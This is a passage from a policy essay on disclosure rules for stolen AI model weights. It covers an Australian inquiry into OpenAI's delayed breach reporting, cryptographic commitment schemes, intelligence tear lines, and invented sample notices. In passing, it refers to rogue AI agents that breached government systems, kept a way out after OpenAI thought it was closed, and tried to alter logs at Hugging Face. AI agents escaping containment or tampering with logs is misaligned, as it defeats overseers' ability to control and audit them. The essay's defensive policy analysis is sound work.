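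At the hearing Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised. He said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it is "better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. Asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had seen a technical problem and looked for technical contacts (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*). The company now notifies victims before it fully understands what happened, and it reported a later hack in New South Wales within 48 hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

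The public learned the wording of the email because ABC News obtained it. OpenAI's supporting evidence has apparently stayed between the company and the agency, without a stated reason, though there is an obvious reason to keep a description of a vulnerability in a government server secret. Kwon said OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and the public does not know who most of them are.

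The government also kept quiet for the nine days between its own confirmation of the flaw and the announcement, and the messages show staff worrying that OpenAI would go public before Canberra was ready. They may have wanted to finish the repairs or to control the news, and an outsider cannot easily tell which mattered more. Andrew Hastie, an opposition frontbencher, accused the government of lacking transparency and asked "Why now?", according to 2GB's *'Why now?'* (2026).

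None of this proves that OpenAI hid the breach in bad faith. Kwon's explanation is plausible, but a company acting in bad faith would say the same thing. Services Australia could examine its own server, and it confirmed OpenAI's claim within five days. A state notified of stolen weights has no such server, and everything it could check is on the developer's premises in another country. It therefore depends much more on the sender's candour.

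Australia has since chosen to make reporting compulsory. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including a duty to report AI incidents within set time limits, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that they would welcome such a duty and conceded that reporting was at their own discretion, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, though the reporting deadline had not been set, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. An agreement between states could offer similar protection by providing that a prompt notice is not an admission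 of fault. This would weaken the motive to hide, which the checks below do not address.

### Facts a sender may never leave out

An agreement can name a few facts that no exception covers. The longer list suggested earlier, with the model's identity and the period of access, suits states that trust one another. But a sender may have good reason to keep the model's name from a government it suspects, so a list without exceptions has to be shorter. This one is a proposal, and no government has adopted it:

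- that someone has copied a model's weights, or that the developer suspects it
- whether the thief took all of them, part of them, or an amount not yet known
- the kinds of attack that recipients should prepare for
- a contact who can answer questions
- the subjects on which the sender has left something out

A minimum works because nobody has to judge the sender's motives. Any recipient can see that a notice without one of these facts breaks the agreement. The last item helps most with invisible omissions. A recipient who reads "entry route: details withheld" knows what to ask about. Without that line, the recipient may assume that the developer doesn't know the entry route.

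A state that wants to get around a minimum disclosure requirement usually uses vague wording. "The model could assist a range of harmful activities" would satisfy the third item without giving the notified state any useful information. Fixed questions, such as whether the model can find unknown software flaws without human help, are harder to evade when the only possible answers are "yes", "no" and "not tested". A state might also claim that the theft itself is secret, and Article 6 of the CPPNM leaves that argument open. A short delay with an end date meets the need for secrecy better than an exemption, which a government could stretch to cover almost any theft.

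It is hard to decide whether the notice should include the date the developer discovered the theft. In Australia, that date exposed the company's delay, and a government that wants to hide its own slowness will want to omit it. But the date also helps the thief, so the sender can leave it out at first and bind itself to reveal the true date later, using the commitment method described below.

### Reasons and expiry dates

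If the sender must write down a reason for each omission, an official has to choose one and attach a name to it. A weight-breach agreement could also prohibit some reasons in advance. Executive Order 13526 forbids US officials to classify information in order to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment, and the agreement could copy that ban almost word for word. The ban would rarely stop a determined official, but it would give a junior one grounds to object.

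Reasons for withholding information soon become formulaic. In 2026 a US judge rejected a boilerplate "congressional records" label that had kept agency emails from the public, according to American Oversight's *Judge Rejects Boilerplate “Congressional Records” Label Used to Shield Agency Emails* (2026). American Oversight campaigns for the release of government records, so it is not a neutral source, but the example shows why someone needs the power to reject such reasons. Between two states there is normally no judge to do this. Because a reason can itself reveal a secret, an agreement could offer a short list of broad ones, with "state security" covering both informers and broken sensors, though broad reasons explain less.

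With an expiry date, the sender has to act to keep a fact secret, so the recipient does not have to keep asking for it. The best expiry dates combine a triggering event with a latest date, as the release sequence above does for software flaws. They work poorly for information about informers, who may be in danger for life.

Expiry dates on secrecy usually fail because they are routinely extended. A second extension should therefore require a new reason and approval from a more senior official than the first. An expiry date also doesn't help people who need the information before that date. The B-29 report, for example, became public more than forty years after the widows lost their case.

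### A reviewer who sees the whole file

Even when the sender gives reasons and dates for its omissions, it alone decides whether they are justified. A reviewer can read the full report and tell the recipients only whether each omission is justified. The reviewer needs technical skill, because judging whether a product's name would help another thief requires knowing how hard the product's flaw is to find. Having the reviewer work in the sender's offices and take no copy limits the risk of a leak, though one more person still knows the withheld information.

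American experience suggests that this check would find many cases of unnecessary secrecy. Since 1996 an interagency panel has heard appeals against decisions to keep documents classified, and it has released at least part of most documents it has ruled on. People presumably appeal the more doubtful decisions, so the average decision is probably sounder than that record implies.

A reviewer can judge only what the sender puts in the file. OpenAI, for instance, chose which dates the outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion could examine. A reviewer of a weight theft should be able to ask for the original logs and interview the engineers in private. Finding a suitable reviewer is also hard. Neither the United States nor China would accept an expert from the other, and many engineers with the right skills have worked for a frontier developer. The most realistic choice is an expert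 from a third country whom both sides approve in advance, since negotiating over names in the week after a theft would take too long.

The reviewer also needs a way to disagree. They could send all recipients one sentence, such as "I do not consider the omission under 'entry route' justified", which would reveal no secret but embarrass the notifying state enough to matter.

### Questions with a deadline

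Many of the facts Australians now have about the Medicare breach came out because someone had a right to ask. Kwon gave his reasons under questioning. According to HeadTopics, the Australian Federal Police told the same inquiry in a written answer that it had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, a fact no notice would have mentioned.

A deadline achieves little if nothing happens when it passes. In October 2025 Senator Payman sought documents on aged-care technology spending, due by 21 November. The minister replied three days late that the request covered 130,000 pages and would take thousands of hours, according to The Weekly Source, a trade publication. He offered a private briefing instead. The excuse may have been true, but such a broad request made it easy to give. Questions about a notice should be few and narrow, such as "Did the thief also take the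 code needed to run the model?"

The recipient can also reveal what it knows by asking questions. If a government asks whether the thief used a particular server, the sender learns that the government knows about that server. The government may prefer to ask the reviewer, who can check the file without telling the sender which entry mattered.

An agreement might allow three days to answer questions that defenders need answered and fourteen days for the rest, though these periods are only suggestions. The sender could refuse to answer but would have to give one of the agreed reasons, and a log open to all parties would show unanswered questions. Publicity was the only pressure WHO had when Tanzania would not supply its test results. This check is weakest in a channel between two states, because no other party would see the unanswered questions.

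### Committing to a report without showing it

A government can also change its report after learning what others know. Suppose a foreign cloud company reveals in August that it warned the developer in May. If the report does not mention the warning, officials can add it and claim it was always there. Cryptographic commitment prevents this. The government hands over a short digital fingerprint of the full report on the first day, and can later prove that the report it releases is the original.

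The fingerprint comes from a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length. SHA3-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits, which fit into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different string. The procedure has four steps:

1. The sender finishes the full report, *m*, and generates a random number, *r*, 256 bits long.
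2. It computes C = H(r ‖ m), where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by".
3. It sends C with the notice and keeps *r* and *m* secret.
4. When the need for secrecy ends, it sends *r* and *m*. Each recipient computes H(r ‖ m) and checks that the result equals C.

The random number *r* stops recipients from working out the hidden text by guessing. If the sender hashed only the words "Insider involved: yes", a recipient could hash that sentence and the version ending in "no", and see which matched. With *r* in front, the recipient would also have to guess a number with 2^256 possible values.

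To cheat, the sender would have to prepare two reports with the same fingerprint. Doing this by brute force takes about 2^(n/2) attempts for an n-bit hash, so here 2^128, or roughly 3.4 × 10^38. At 10^21 attempts per second, that is about 11 billion years. The estimate assumes that nobody finds a shortcut, as people have for older functions. In 2017 researchers produced two different PDF files with the same fingerprint under SHA-1, once a standard. Governments can guard against this by combining functions so that the result stays secure as long as at least one of them is sound. Each side could then contribute a function it trusts.

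*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes a scheme of this kind for North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of nuclear sites before serious talks, but North Korea feared the list would be used to target the sites. Under the proposal, North Korea would commit to the complete list at the start and reveal one site at a time as the talks progressed.

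Checking a single fingerprint requires seeing the whole file, so the paper uses a Merkle tree, which hashes each part separately and then hashes the results together in pairs until one string, the root, remains. In a weight-breach report with eight parts, each part would have its own random number and its own fingerprint, L1 to L8.

- A = H(L1, L2), B = H(L3, L4), C = H(L5, L6), D = H(L7, L8)
- E = H(A, B), F = H(C, D)
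- Root = H(E, F)

At first, the sender hands over only the root. To reveal part 3, for example the dates, it supplies the text of that part, its random number, and the strings L4, A and F. The recipient computes L3, then B, then E, then the root, and checks that the result matches the root it already holds. The recipient learns nothing about the other seven parts.

In the North Korean design, every point on a map grid has a place in the tree, whether or not there is a site there. At a resolution of one minute of latitude and longitude, the grid has 151,200 points. If American intelligence suspected an undeclared site at one point, North Korea could prove whether that point was on its list without revealing any other entry. A weight-breach report could similarly use a fixed form with an entry for every subject, even if the entry is "nothing known". The sender could not then skip the question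 about earlier warnings without recipients noticing, and recipients would eventually see its answer.

The scheme also includes a random number from the inspectors, which proves that the declaring state computed its fingerprint after receiving the number. For a weight breach, this would matter mostly for updates, since first accounts are often wrong. On 6 July, for example, OpenAI mistakenly thought it had closed the agents' way out. A sender could commit to a corrected report every week, signing each new fingerprint together with the previous one. Recipients could later see how the account changed and distinguish an honest correction from a rewritten history.

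A commitment cannot prove that the report is true or complete, because a false report also has a valid fingerprint. Philippe and colleagues would have inspectors visit each site and compare it with the declaration. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, had already identified correctness and completeness as the challenge for any baseline declaration. Later proposals share this limit. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) lets each side challenge the other's past commitments and check selected parts of its inventory, which can expose contradictions but not a consistent lie. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how a state could show that some of its missile silos are empty. The state commits to protected declarations, public random numbers help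 choose the silos, and satellites are used to verify that they are empty.

Satellites cannot observe a developer's network, so a breach report rests largely on the developer's own logs. An intruder may have altered those logs, as the agents at Hugging Face tried to do. Outsiders can check a few facts, such as when a vendor learned of a flaw in its product or whether a cloud company recorded a large transfer. For the rest, recipients depend on the reviewer. A sender could also commit to an incomplete report and keep embarrassing emails in a separate file.

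A commitment also cannot force the sender to open anything. If the sender refuses, or loses the random numbers, recipients are left with 64 meaningless characters. Refusing would look bad, which gives the sender some reason to comply. Software will not solve this either. *Smart treaties* (2025), a study of proposals to enforce treaties through automatic computer contracts, concludes that automated enforcement is hardly possible and that a trusted third party is still necessary. For a weight breach, that party could hold the report and the random numbers under seal and release them on the expiry date.

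If OpenAI had lodged a fingerprint of its internal record on 12 August, parliament could have checked in October whether Kwon's account matched what the company had written at the time. But the email to Services Australia would not have arrived any sooner. Lodging a fingerprint takes little effort and is worth doing, but it guards only against later rewriting, so the other checks have to address late or missing notifications.

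### Is this omission justified?

A sender can use these questions before leaving a fact out, and a reviewer can use them afterwards. A recipient can ask the sender most of them directly. The questions are based on the checks above and the earlier sorting of details, and nobody has tested them on a real notice.

1. **Is the fact part of the agreed minimum?** If so, the sender may not omit it, whatever the reason.
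2. **Who would be harmed by disclosure, and how?** "It is sensitive" does not answer this. "Two developers still run the unfixed product" does.
3. **Would the harm occur if only this recipient had the fact, under the limits marked on the notice?** If not, the sender should share it under those limits.
4. **Does the thief already know it, or has someone published it?** Then secrecy mainly keeps it from defenders.
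5. **Would a vaguer version do?** A category can replace a product name, and a month can replace a date.
6. **What will the recipient fail to do without it?** If a defender would stay exposed, the sender needs a much better reason, or should warn that defender privately.
7. **Who gains from the silence?** If it is mostly the developer, its regulator or a minister, someone with no stake in the answer should decide.
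8. **Would the sender still omit the fact if it reflected well on the sender?** An official who hesitates here should ask for a review.
9. **When does the secrecy end, and who must act to extend it?** An omission with no end date needs a reason that will not fade, such as an informer's safety.
10. **Can anyone check later?** The fact should be in a report that the sender has committed to, or in a file that the reviewer has read.

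## One breach written up at three levels of detail

Even after sensitive details are left out, a breach notice has to be useful to its readers. An engineer at another developer urgently needs a product name, while a foreign minister needs to know what the stolen model can do. Intelligence services have long handled a similar problem by putting a cleared summary at the bottom of a secret report, below a tear line.

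### How intelligence services write cleared versions

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence set the US rules on tear lines in *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a September 2012 directive that the Federation of American Scientists still listed as the current version in July 2026. Under the directive, the cleared text gives the substance of a report without identifying sources, methods or operations. An agency may cut facts, but the text must stay consistent with the original message. If a report contains threat information and recipients need the originator's consent to share it, the agency must normally issue a tear line with it.

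Agencies may leave out eight categories of information, including anything that would identify a source and information from a foreign government that has restricted its use. None of the categories is specifically for embarrassing information, but the last covers whatever an agency head exempts with the prior agreement of the Director of National Intelligence.

A reader who needs a cleared version can request one and propose wording for the originator's approval. The originator normally has seven days to respond, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent. It must explain any refusal, and the requester can appeal to the head of the originating agency. Agency heads can take unresolved disputes to the Director. A weight-breach agreement could borrow the deadlines and the duty to explain refusals, but it would need a reviewer for appeals because two governments have no common superior.

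The directive also requires agencies to label the source "potentially credible" or "undetermined" when they pass on raw reports of threats to targets in the United States, and to tell recipients if that assessment changes. A foreign government needs these assessments even more, because it usually cannot check the source itself. The Korea Times' *US could not verify Israeli warnings of Iran plots against Trump* (2026) describes several Israeli warnings that American intelligence could not independently confirm. The White House and the Secret Service acted on them anyway, and in July they secretly moved the president to a different aircraft for his flight out of Turkey. Recipients will often act on an unverified warning if the precaution is minor compared with the danger, which also gives a dishonest sender a way to influence them.

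### When an agency may decide not to warn

Under a separate directive from July 2015, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Duty to Warn*, an agency with credible and specific information that someone is about to be killed, seriously injured or kidnapped must warn the intended victim or the people responsible for protecting them. The duty also covers threats against institutions and buildings. It extends to foreigners, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015) called remarkable.

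The theft of the weights does not trigger this duty, because nobody's life is at risk yet. The duty would probably apply if an informer reported that a buyer planned to use the stolen model to kill patients by disabling equipment at a named hospital.

The directive gives six examples of grounds on which an agency may waive the warning:

- The victim, or whoever protects the victim, already knows about the specific threat.
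- The victim is at risk only because of taking part in an armed conflict.
- There is a reasonable basis for believing that the victim is a terrorist, an assassin, a drug trafficker or involved in violent crime.
- A warning would "unduly endanger" American personnel, sources, methods or operations.
- The information came from a foreign partner, and a warning would unduly endanger that partner's personnel, sources, methods or operations.
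- There is no reasonable way to warn the victim.

Because of the word "unduly", some danger to a source is not enough to justify a waiver. The directive has other safeguards that suit a weight-breach notice. One senior officer confirms that the information meets the threshold for a warning, and a different one decides on any waiver. Doubts about the threshold count in favour of warning, unless a ground for waiver applies. Agencies must also record each decision not to warn. A notifying state could similarly have one official approve the notice and another approve the omissions.

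Agencies may deliver a warning anonymously if nothing else would protect their sources. Anonymous warnings would work badly for stolen weights, because recipients need to confirm that a notice is genuine before they shut anything down. A later US statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Requirements with respect to duty to warn former senior officials*, is a more useful model. When an agency warns a person in the United States whom the federal government protects, it must immediately tell that person's protectors too. A notifying state can likewise warn a developer and the developer's national cyber response team at the same time.

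### An invented breach

The breach and notices below are invented, including State A, the supplier and its Product S. No government has issued notices like these.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March, 09:00 UTC (hour 0) | A developer in State A discovers that someone copied all the weights of an unreleased model through a flaw in Product S, another company's software. Twelve AI developers use Product S, including this one, and it has no other customers. |
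| 2 March, 09:00 (hour 24) | The developer reports the theft to State A. It has already told the supplier. |
| 2 March, 15:00 (hour 30) | State A warns the other 11 developers and the three other states where some of them are based. |
| 3 March, 09:00 (hour 48) | The supplier sends all 12 customers a fix privately. |
| 4 March, 09:00 (hour 72) | Four of the 12 have installed it. |
| 8 March (day 7) | State A notifies all parties to a weight-breach agreement at 09:00 and the public at 15:00. |
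| 10 March (day 9) | A newspaper names Product S. Three developers have not installed the fix. |
| 15 March (day 14) | All 12 have installed it. |

State A has two further secrets. The developer's alarms missed the copying, and an informer has told State A's intelligence service that the thieves are discussing a sale. State A does not suspect that any recipient of its notification committed the theft. The example leaves aside the reporting laws that could oblige the supplier to tell other governments sooner.

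The slow repairs are realistic. FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) notes that customers delay fixes because testing takes time and they fear an update will break something. It suggests using a coordinator for flaws that affect many companies. In the United States, the coordinator could be the Treasury-led AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which President Trump ordered in June to coordinate patch distribution, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

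Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that intruders attacked a cloud provider hosting development machines for Fireworks, which sells AI tools and infrastructure. From there they reached customer data. Fireworks notified the affected customers and gave the public a general account. One customer, the software company Notion, published its own notice, so a supplier cannot count on its account being the only public one.

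### The notice to affected states and developers

This notice goes to the three national response teams and the security staff of the 11 developers. It uses TLP labels for sharing and PAP labels for permitted actions.

> **Notice 1: copying of AI model weights**
> 15:00 UTC, 2 March. Call the number we agreed with you to confirm that this notice is genuine.
>
> State A provides this notice in confidence and is the source of all the information in it. TLP labels are used as defined in FIRST's TLP version 2.0. "Organisation" means the response team or developer that received this notice.
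>
> **TLP:AMBER+STRICT**
>
> 1. Between 9 and 26 February an intruder copied all the weights of an AI model from a developer in State A.
> 2. The intruder got in through a flaw in Product S. Switch Product S off now if you can. The supplier expects to send you a fix at 09:00 UTC on 3 March. *PAP:GREEN*
> 3. Search your logs from 9 February onwards for the addresses in Annex 1. You may set alerts for them. Do not block them before 15:00 UTC on 8 March unless you see an attempt to reach model weights. *PAP:AMBER*
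> 4. We judge with moderate confidence that other groups may obtain the model from the intruder.
> 5. We have withheld details of the developer's systems and of the investigation.
> 6. Our duty officer answers questions at any hour on the number in Annex 2. Annex 3, for response teams only, names the model and the developer.
>
> **TEAR LINE**
>
> **TLP:AMBER, PAP:GREEN.** Response teams may give the text below to operators of essential services.
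>
> A group of attackers can now find unknown flaws in software much faster than before. For the next month, install security updates on internet-facing systems within 48 hours of their release, and check that you can restore your systems from backups.

Paragraph 2 names the product without describing the flaw. FIRST recommends the same for early public warnings. They may give the product's name, the worst-case impact and the place where further advice will appear, but no hint of how to exploit the flaw. The developers can switch Product S off without knowing more than this.

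Paragraph 4 presents the informer's news as a judgement that any analyst could have reached. The American label "potentially credible" would help recipients more, but a thief who saw it in the notice could infer that there was a source to look for. For the same reason, the list of withheld subjects omits "the basis for paragraph 4". The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has called for guidance on describing sources at various classification levels. State A might write "an informer in the group" in its own file and "a human source" in a summary for a close ally's intelligence service. The notice doesn't mention the source.

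The text below the tear line omits the theft because hundreds of hospitals and power companies may read it before State A announces anything. It still explains why updates are suddenly urgent. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, warns that customers are far less likely to install a fix if the vendor does not mention the flaw behind it.

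### The notice to all parties

> **Notice 2: copying of AI model weights**
> 09:00 UTC, 8 March. Call the number we agreed with you to confirm that this notice is genuine.
>
> State A provides this notice in confidence and is the source of all the information in it. TLP labels have the meanings in FIRST's version 2.0.
>
> **TLP:AMBER, PAP:GREEN.** National response teams may give this notice to AI developers, cloud companies and operators of essential services in their countries.
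>
> 1. Between 9 and 26 February an intruder copied all the weights of an AI model from a developer in State A.
> 2. Can the model find unknown software flaws without human help? *Yes.* Can it break into a typical company network without human help? *Yes.* Can it help a non-expert make a biological weapon? *Not tested.*
> 3. The intruder used a flaw in a supplier's software. The supplier has told all its customers and given them a fix.
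> 4. Search your logs for the addresses in Annex 1. Do not block them before 15:00 UTC today, when we will announce the theft, unless you see an attempt to reach model weights. *PAP:AMBER until 15:00*
> 5. Other groups may obtain the model from the intruder. We have moderate confidence in this judgement.
> 6. We will name the product when every customer has installed the fix, and no later than 2 April. We have also withheld details of the developer's systems and of the investigation, and will review that decision on 8 June.
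> 7. Annex 2 contains the digital fingerprint of our full report. We will answer urgent questions within three days. Annex 3, for response teams only (TLP:AMBER+STRICT), names the model and the developer.

The release sequence proposed earlier would let all parties learn the specific flaw once a fix exists. State A withholds even the product's name because all 12 customers already know it and no other recipient can use it.

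State A also marks the entry route AMBER, although a broad category would normally be GREEN. AI developers probably share a small number of specialised suppliers, so "a supplier's software" gives an attacker a short list to search.

### The public notice

> **Theft of an AI model.** 15:00 UTC, 8 March. **TLP:CLEAR.** An intruder has copied an advanced AI model from a developer in State A and can now run it without the developer's safeguards. We have told other governments. The model is good at finding flaws in software and at writing convincing messages. Turn on automatic updates on your phone and computer. If someone contacts you to ask for money or a password, check by calling a number you already have. We have found no sign that the intruder took customers' data. We are not yet naming the developer or describing how the intruder got in. We will publish both by 2 April.

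The last paragraph gives a date without a reason, because the reason would reveal to attackers that other developers are still exposed. Similarly, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009) requires officials to mark a classified document with a concise reason for the secrecy, but lets them omit the reason if it would reveal more classified information.

Security bodies disagree about how much an early public warning should contain. FIRST approves of naming the product in advance. In April 2016, for example, the makers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, announced that fixes for serious flaws would arrive in five days, so that users could prepare. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* advises "Don't tease", arguing that a skilled person can find a flaw after hearing only that one exists in some feature of a product. OpenSSL had far too many users to contact privately,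 so a public announcement was the only way to warn them. Naming Product S on 8 March would have helped nobody, because its customers already knew.

### What each notice contains

| Fact | Affected states and developers, 2 March | All parties, 8 March | Public, 8 March | Reason for any omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of all the weights | AMBER+STRICT, PAP:AMBER | AMBER, PAP:GREEN | CLEAR, PAP:CLEAR (says "model") | None |
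| Attacks to prepare for | AMBER, PAP:GREEN | AMBER, PAP:GREEN | CLEAR, PAP:CLEAR | None |
| Names of the model and developer | Response teams only: AMBER+STRICT, PAP:AMBER | Response teams only: AMBER+STRICT, PAP:AMBER | Omitted | Attackers could look up the developer's suppliers |
| Period of access | AMBER+STRICT, PAP:AMBER | AMBER, PAP:AMBER | Omitted | The thief would learn how much of the intrusion investigators have traced |
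| Entry through a supplier | AMBER+STRICT, PAP:GREEN | AMBER, PAP:GREEN | Omitted | Attackers would have a short list to search |
| Name of Product S | AMBER+STRICT, PAP:GREEN | Omitted | Omitted | All its customers know already |
| Nature of the flaw | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Customers can switch the product off or install the fix without it |
| Network addresses | AMBER+STRICT, PAP:AMBER, then GREEN | AMBER, PAP:AMBER, then GREEN | Omitted | Some may belong to hacked bystanders who need time to clean up |
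| Possible sale | AMBER+STRICT, PAP:GREEN, as a judgement | AMBER, PAP:GREEN, as a judgement | Omitted | The public needs the same advice whoever has the model |
| Number of developers with the flaw | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | With a list of the supplier's customers, it could identify the product |
| Alarm failure | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Only the developer can repair it |
| File size | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Rivals could estimate the model's running costs |
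| Informer | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | The thieves could identify and harm the informer |

The number of developers looks harmless on its own. But under the US classification order, officials can classify a collection of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new that needs protection.

### A newspaper names the product

On 10 March a newspaper that has a copy of the notice to developers reports that the intruder used Product S. The leak is not surprising, because the notice had 14 recipients. If each independently had a 5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak was about 51%.

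CERT/CC's *Intentional or Accidental Leaks* treats a planned delay in disclosure as over once the flaw is public and recommends that those involved publish whatever advice they have. Even a short statement that a vendor is working on the problem helps people decide what to do. Elsewhere in its guidance, CERT/CC warns vendors not to try to suppress what is already public, because this often draws more attention to it.

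One precedent is from January 2018, when technology companies had agreed to announce serious flaws in computer processors on the 9th. Google published *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018) on the 3rd because press reports and speculation had raised the risk of attack. The Register had reported the flaws that day, according to Pinsent Masons' *Security flaws found in 'most' modern computer processors*. Google listed which of its products were already safe and which required users to act.

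State A has three exposed developers to protect before it confirms anything, since its confirmation would remove any doubt that the newspaper had the right product. Its duty officer phones them first, and all three switch Product S off within two hours. State A then adds this to the public notice:

> **Update, 14:00 UTC, 10 March.** The intruder used a flaw in Product S. The supplier has sent all its customers a fix. Anyone still running Product S should install the fix or switch the product off today.

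State A also has to tell the recipients that the product's name is now labelled CLEAR. A leak does not cancel a TLP label, and under the US order an unauthorised disclosure likewise does not automatically declassify information. Until State A changes the label, a careful response team cannot confirm the name to its own minister's press office, even though newspapers have already published it.

FIRST suggests that a sharing group could expel a member that leaks. CERT/CC recommends no punitive measures, but accepts that people may choose whom to work with in future. Expulsion is of little use to State A when it cannot prove which of the 14 recipients spoke to the newspaper, or whether someone stole the notice, but it can still send the next notice to fewer people.

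### The last developer installs the fix

By 15 March all 12 customers have the fix. CERT/CC counts this as a reason to publish early, and State A updates the public notice again:

> **Update, 12:00 UTC, 15 March.** All twelve AI developers that used Product S have installed the fix. The intruder had access to one developer's systems from 9 to 26 February. Annex 1 names that developer, and Annex 2 lists the network addresses the intruder used. The supplier will publish a technical account by 2 April.

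The technical account takes longer because the supplier of Product S needs time to contact companies whose similar software may have the same flaw. FIRST warns that one vendor's published fix can reveal the same flaw in another's product.

The table shows what each update releases and who decides.

| Detail | 10 March, after the newspaper report | 15 March, after the last repair | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
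| Name of Product S | Released | Already public | State A, after calling the supplier and exposed developers |
| Nature of the flaw | Closed | Closed until the supplier's account, by 2 April | The supplier, within State A's deadline |
| Developer's name | Closed | Released | State A, after consulting the developer |
| Period of access and network addresses | Closed to the public | Released | State A's response team |
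| Number of developers with the flaw | Closed | Released, without saying who was slowest | State A |
| File size | Closed | Closed | The developer, whose secret it is |
| Alarm failure | Closed | Closed until repaired, with a review on 8 June | State A, subject to the independent reviewer |
| Informer | Closed | Closed with no end date | The head of State A's intelligence service |

The review date and independent reviewer matter most for the alarm failure, because disclosing it would embarrass the developer and perhaps its regulator. State A sets no end date for secrecy about the informer, and the US order likewise exempts information that would reveal a human source from its usual time limits on secrecy.

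### Two bad drafts

An inexperienced official might have sent all parties the following draft on 4 March. Its faults are in bold, each followed by a letter.

> **TLP:GREEN** (a)
>
> Between 9 and 26 February an intruder copied all the weights of an AI model from a developer in State A. **The intruder got into Product S as follows:** *(here the draft explains the flaw step by step)* (b). **These eight developers have not yet installed the fix:** *(a list)* (c). **The developer's alarms do not work while backups are running** (d). **On 28 February the thieves discussed a price of $40 million** (e). **The stolen files total 2.4 terabytes** (f). Users of Product S should switch it off until they have installed the fix.

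| Fault | What is wrong | Better |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | GREEN allows sharing with a whole professional community | AMBER, with the permitted readers named |
| (b) | It teaches the next thief the method | "A flaw in a supplier's software" |
| (c) | It tells the next thief where to use it | Leave out; phone the eight developers |
| (d) | It exposes a gap that may take months to close | Leave out |
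| (e) | Few people knew the price, so the thieves can find the informer | "Other groups may obtain the model" |
| (f) | It gives rivals a trade secret | "All the weights" |

The following draft is an overcorrection:

> **TLP:RED** (a)
>
> **An incident involving an advanced AI system recently occurred in State A** (b). **Malicious actors could misuse the system's capabilities** (c). The authorities are investigating. **All necessary measures are in place** (d). **Recipients should remain vigilant** (e). **Further information will follow in due course** (f).

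| Fault | What is wrong | Better |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | It limits a text without secrets to the individuals who receive it | CLEAR |
| (b) | "Incident" could mean a power cut, and "recently" gives no dates to check | "An intruder copied all the weights between 9 and 26 February" |
| (c) | It would be true of almost any model | Answers to fixed questions about capabilities |
| (d) | It suggests that recipients need do nothing | What the developer has done, and what recipients should do |
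| (e) | Nobody knows what to look for | "Search your logs for the addresses in Annex 1" |
| (f) | It gives no date and no contact | "By 2 April", with a phone number |

Business Standard's *FBI warned of Iran-linked threat to US* describes a serious warning that included advice to stay vigilant, a March 2026 FBI report to state and local police. But the report also named the likely targets, the methods used in past plots and how Iran chooses its victims, so an officer who read it knew what to watch for. It became public after a campaign group requested it under open-records laws.

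The empty draft is probably the more common mistake, because nobody can blame its author for a leak. If a second developer later loses its weights, State A can still point to the warning it sent.
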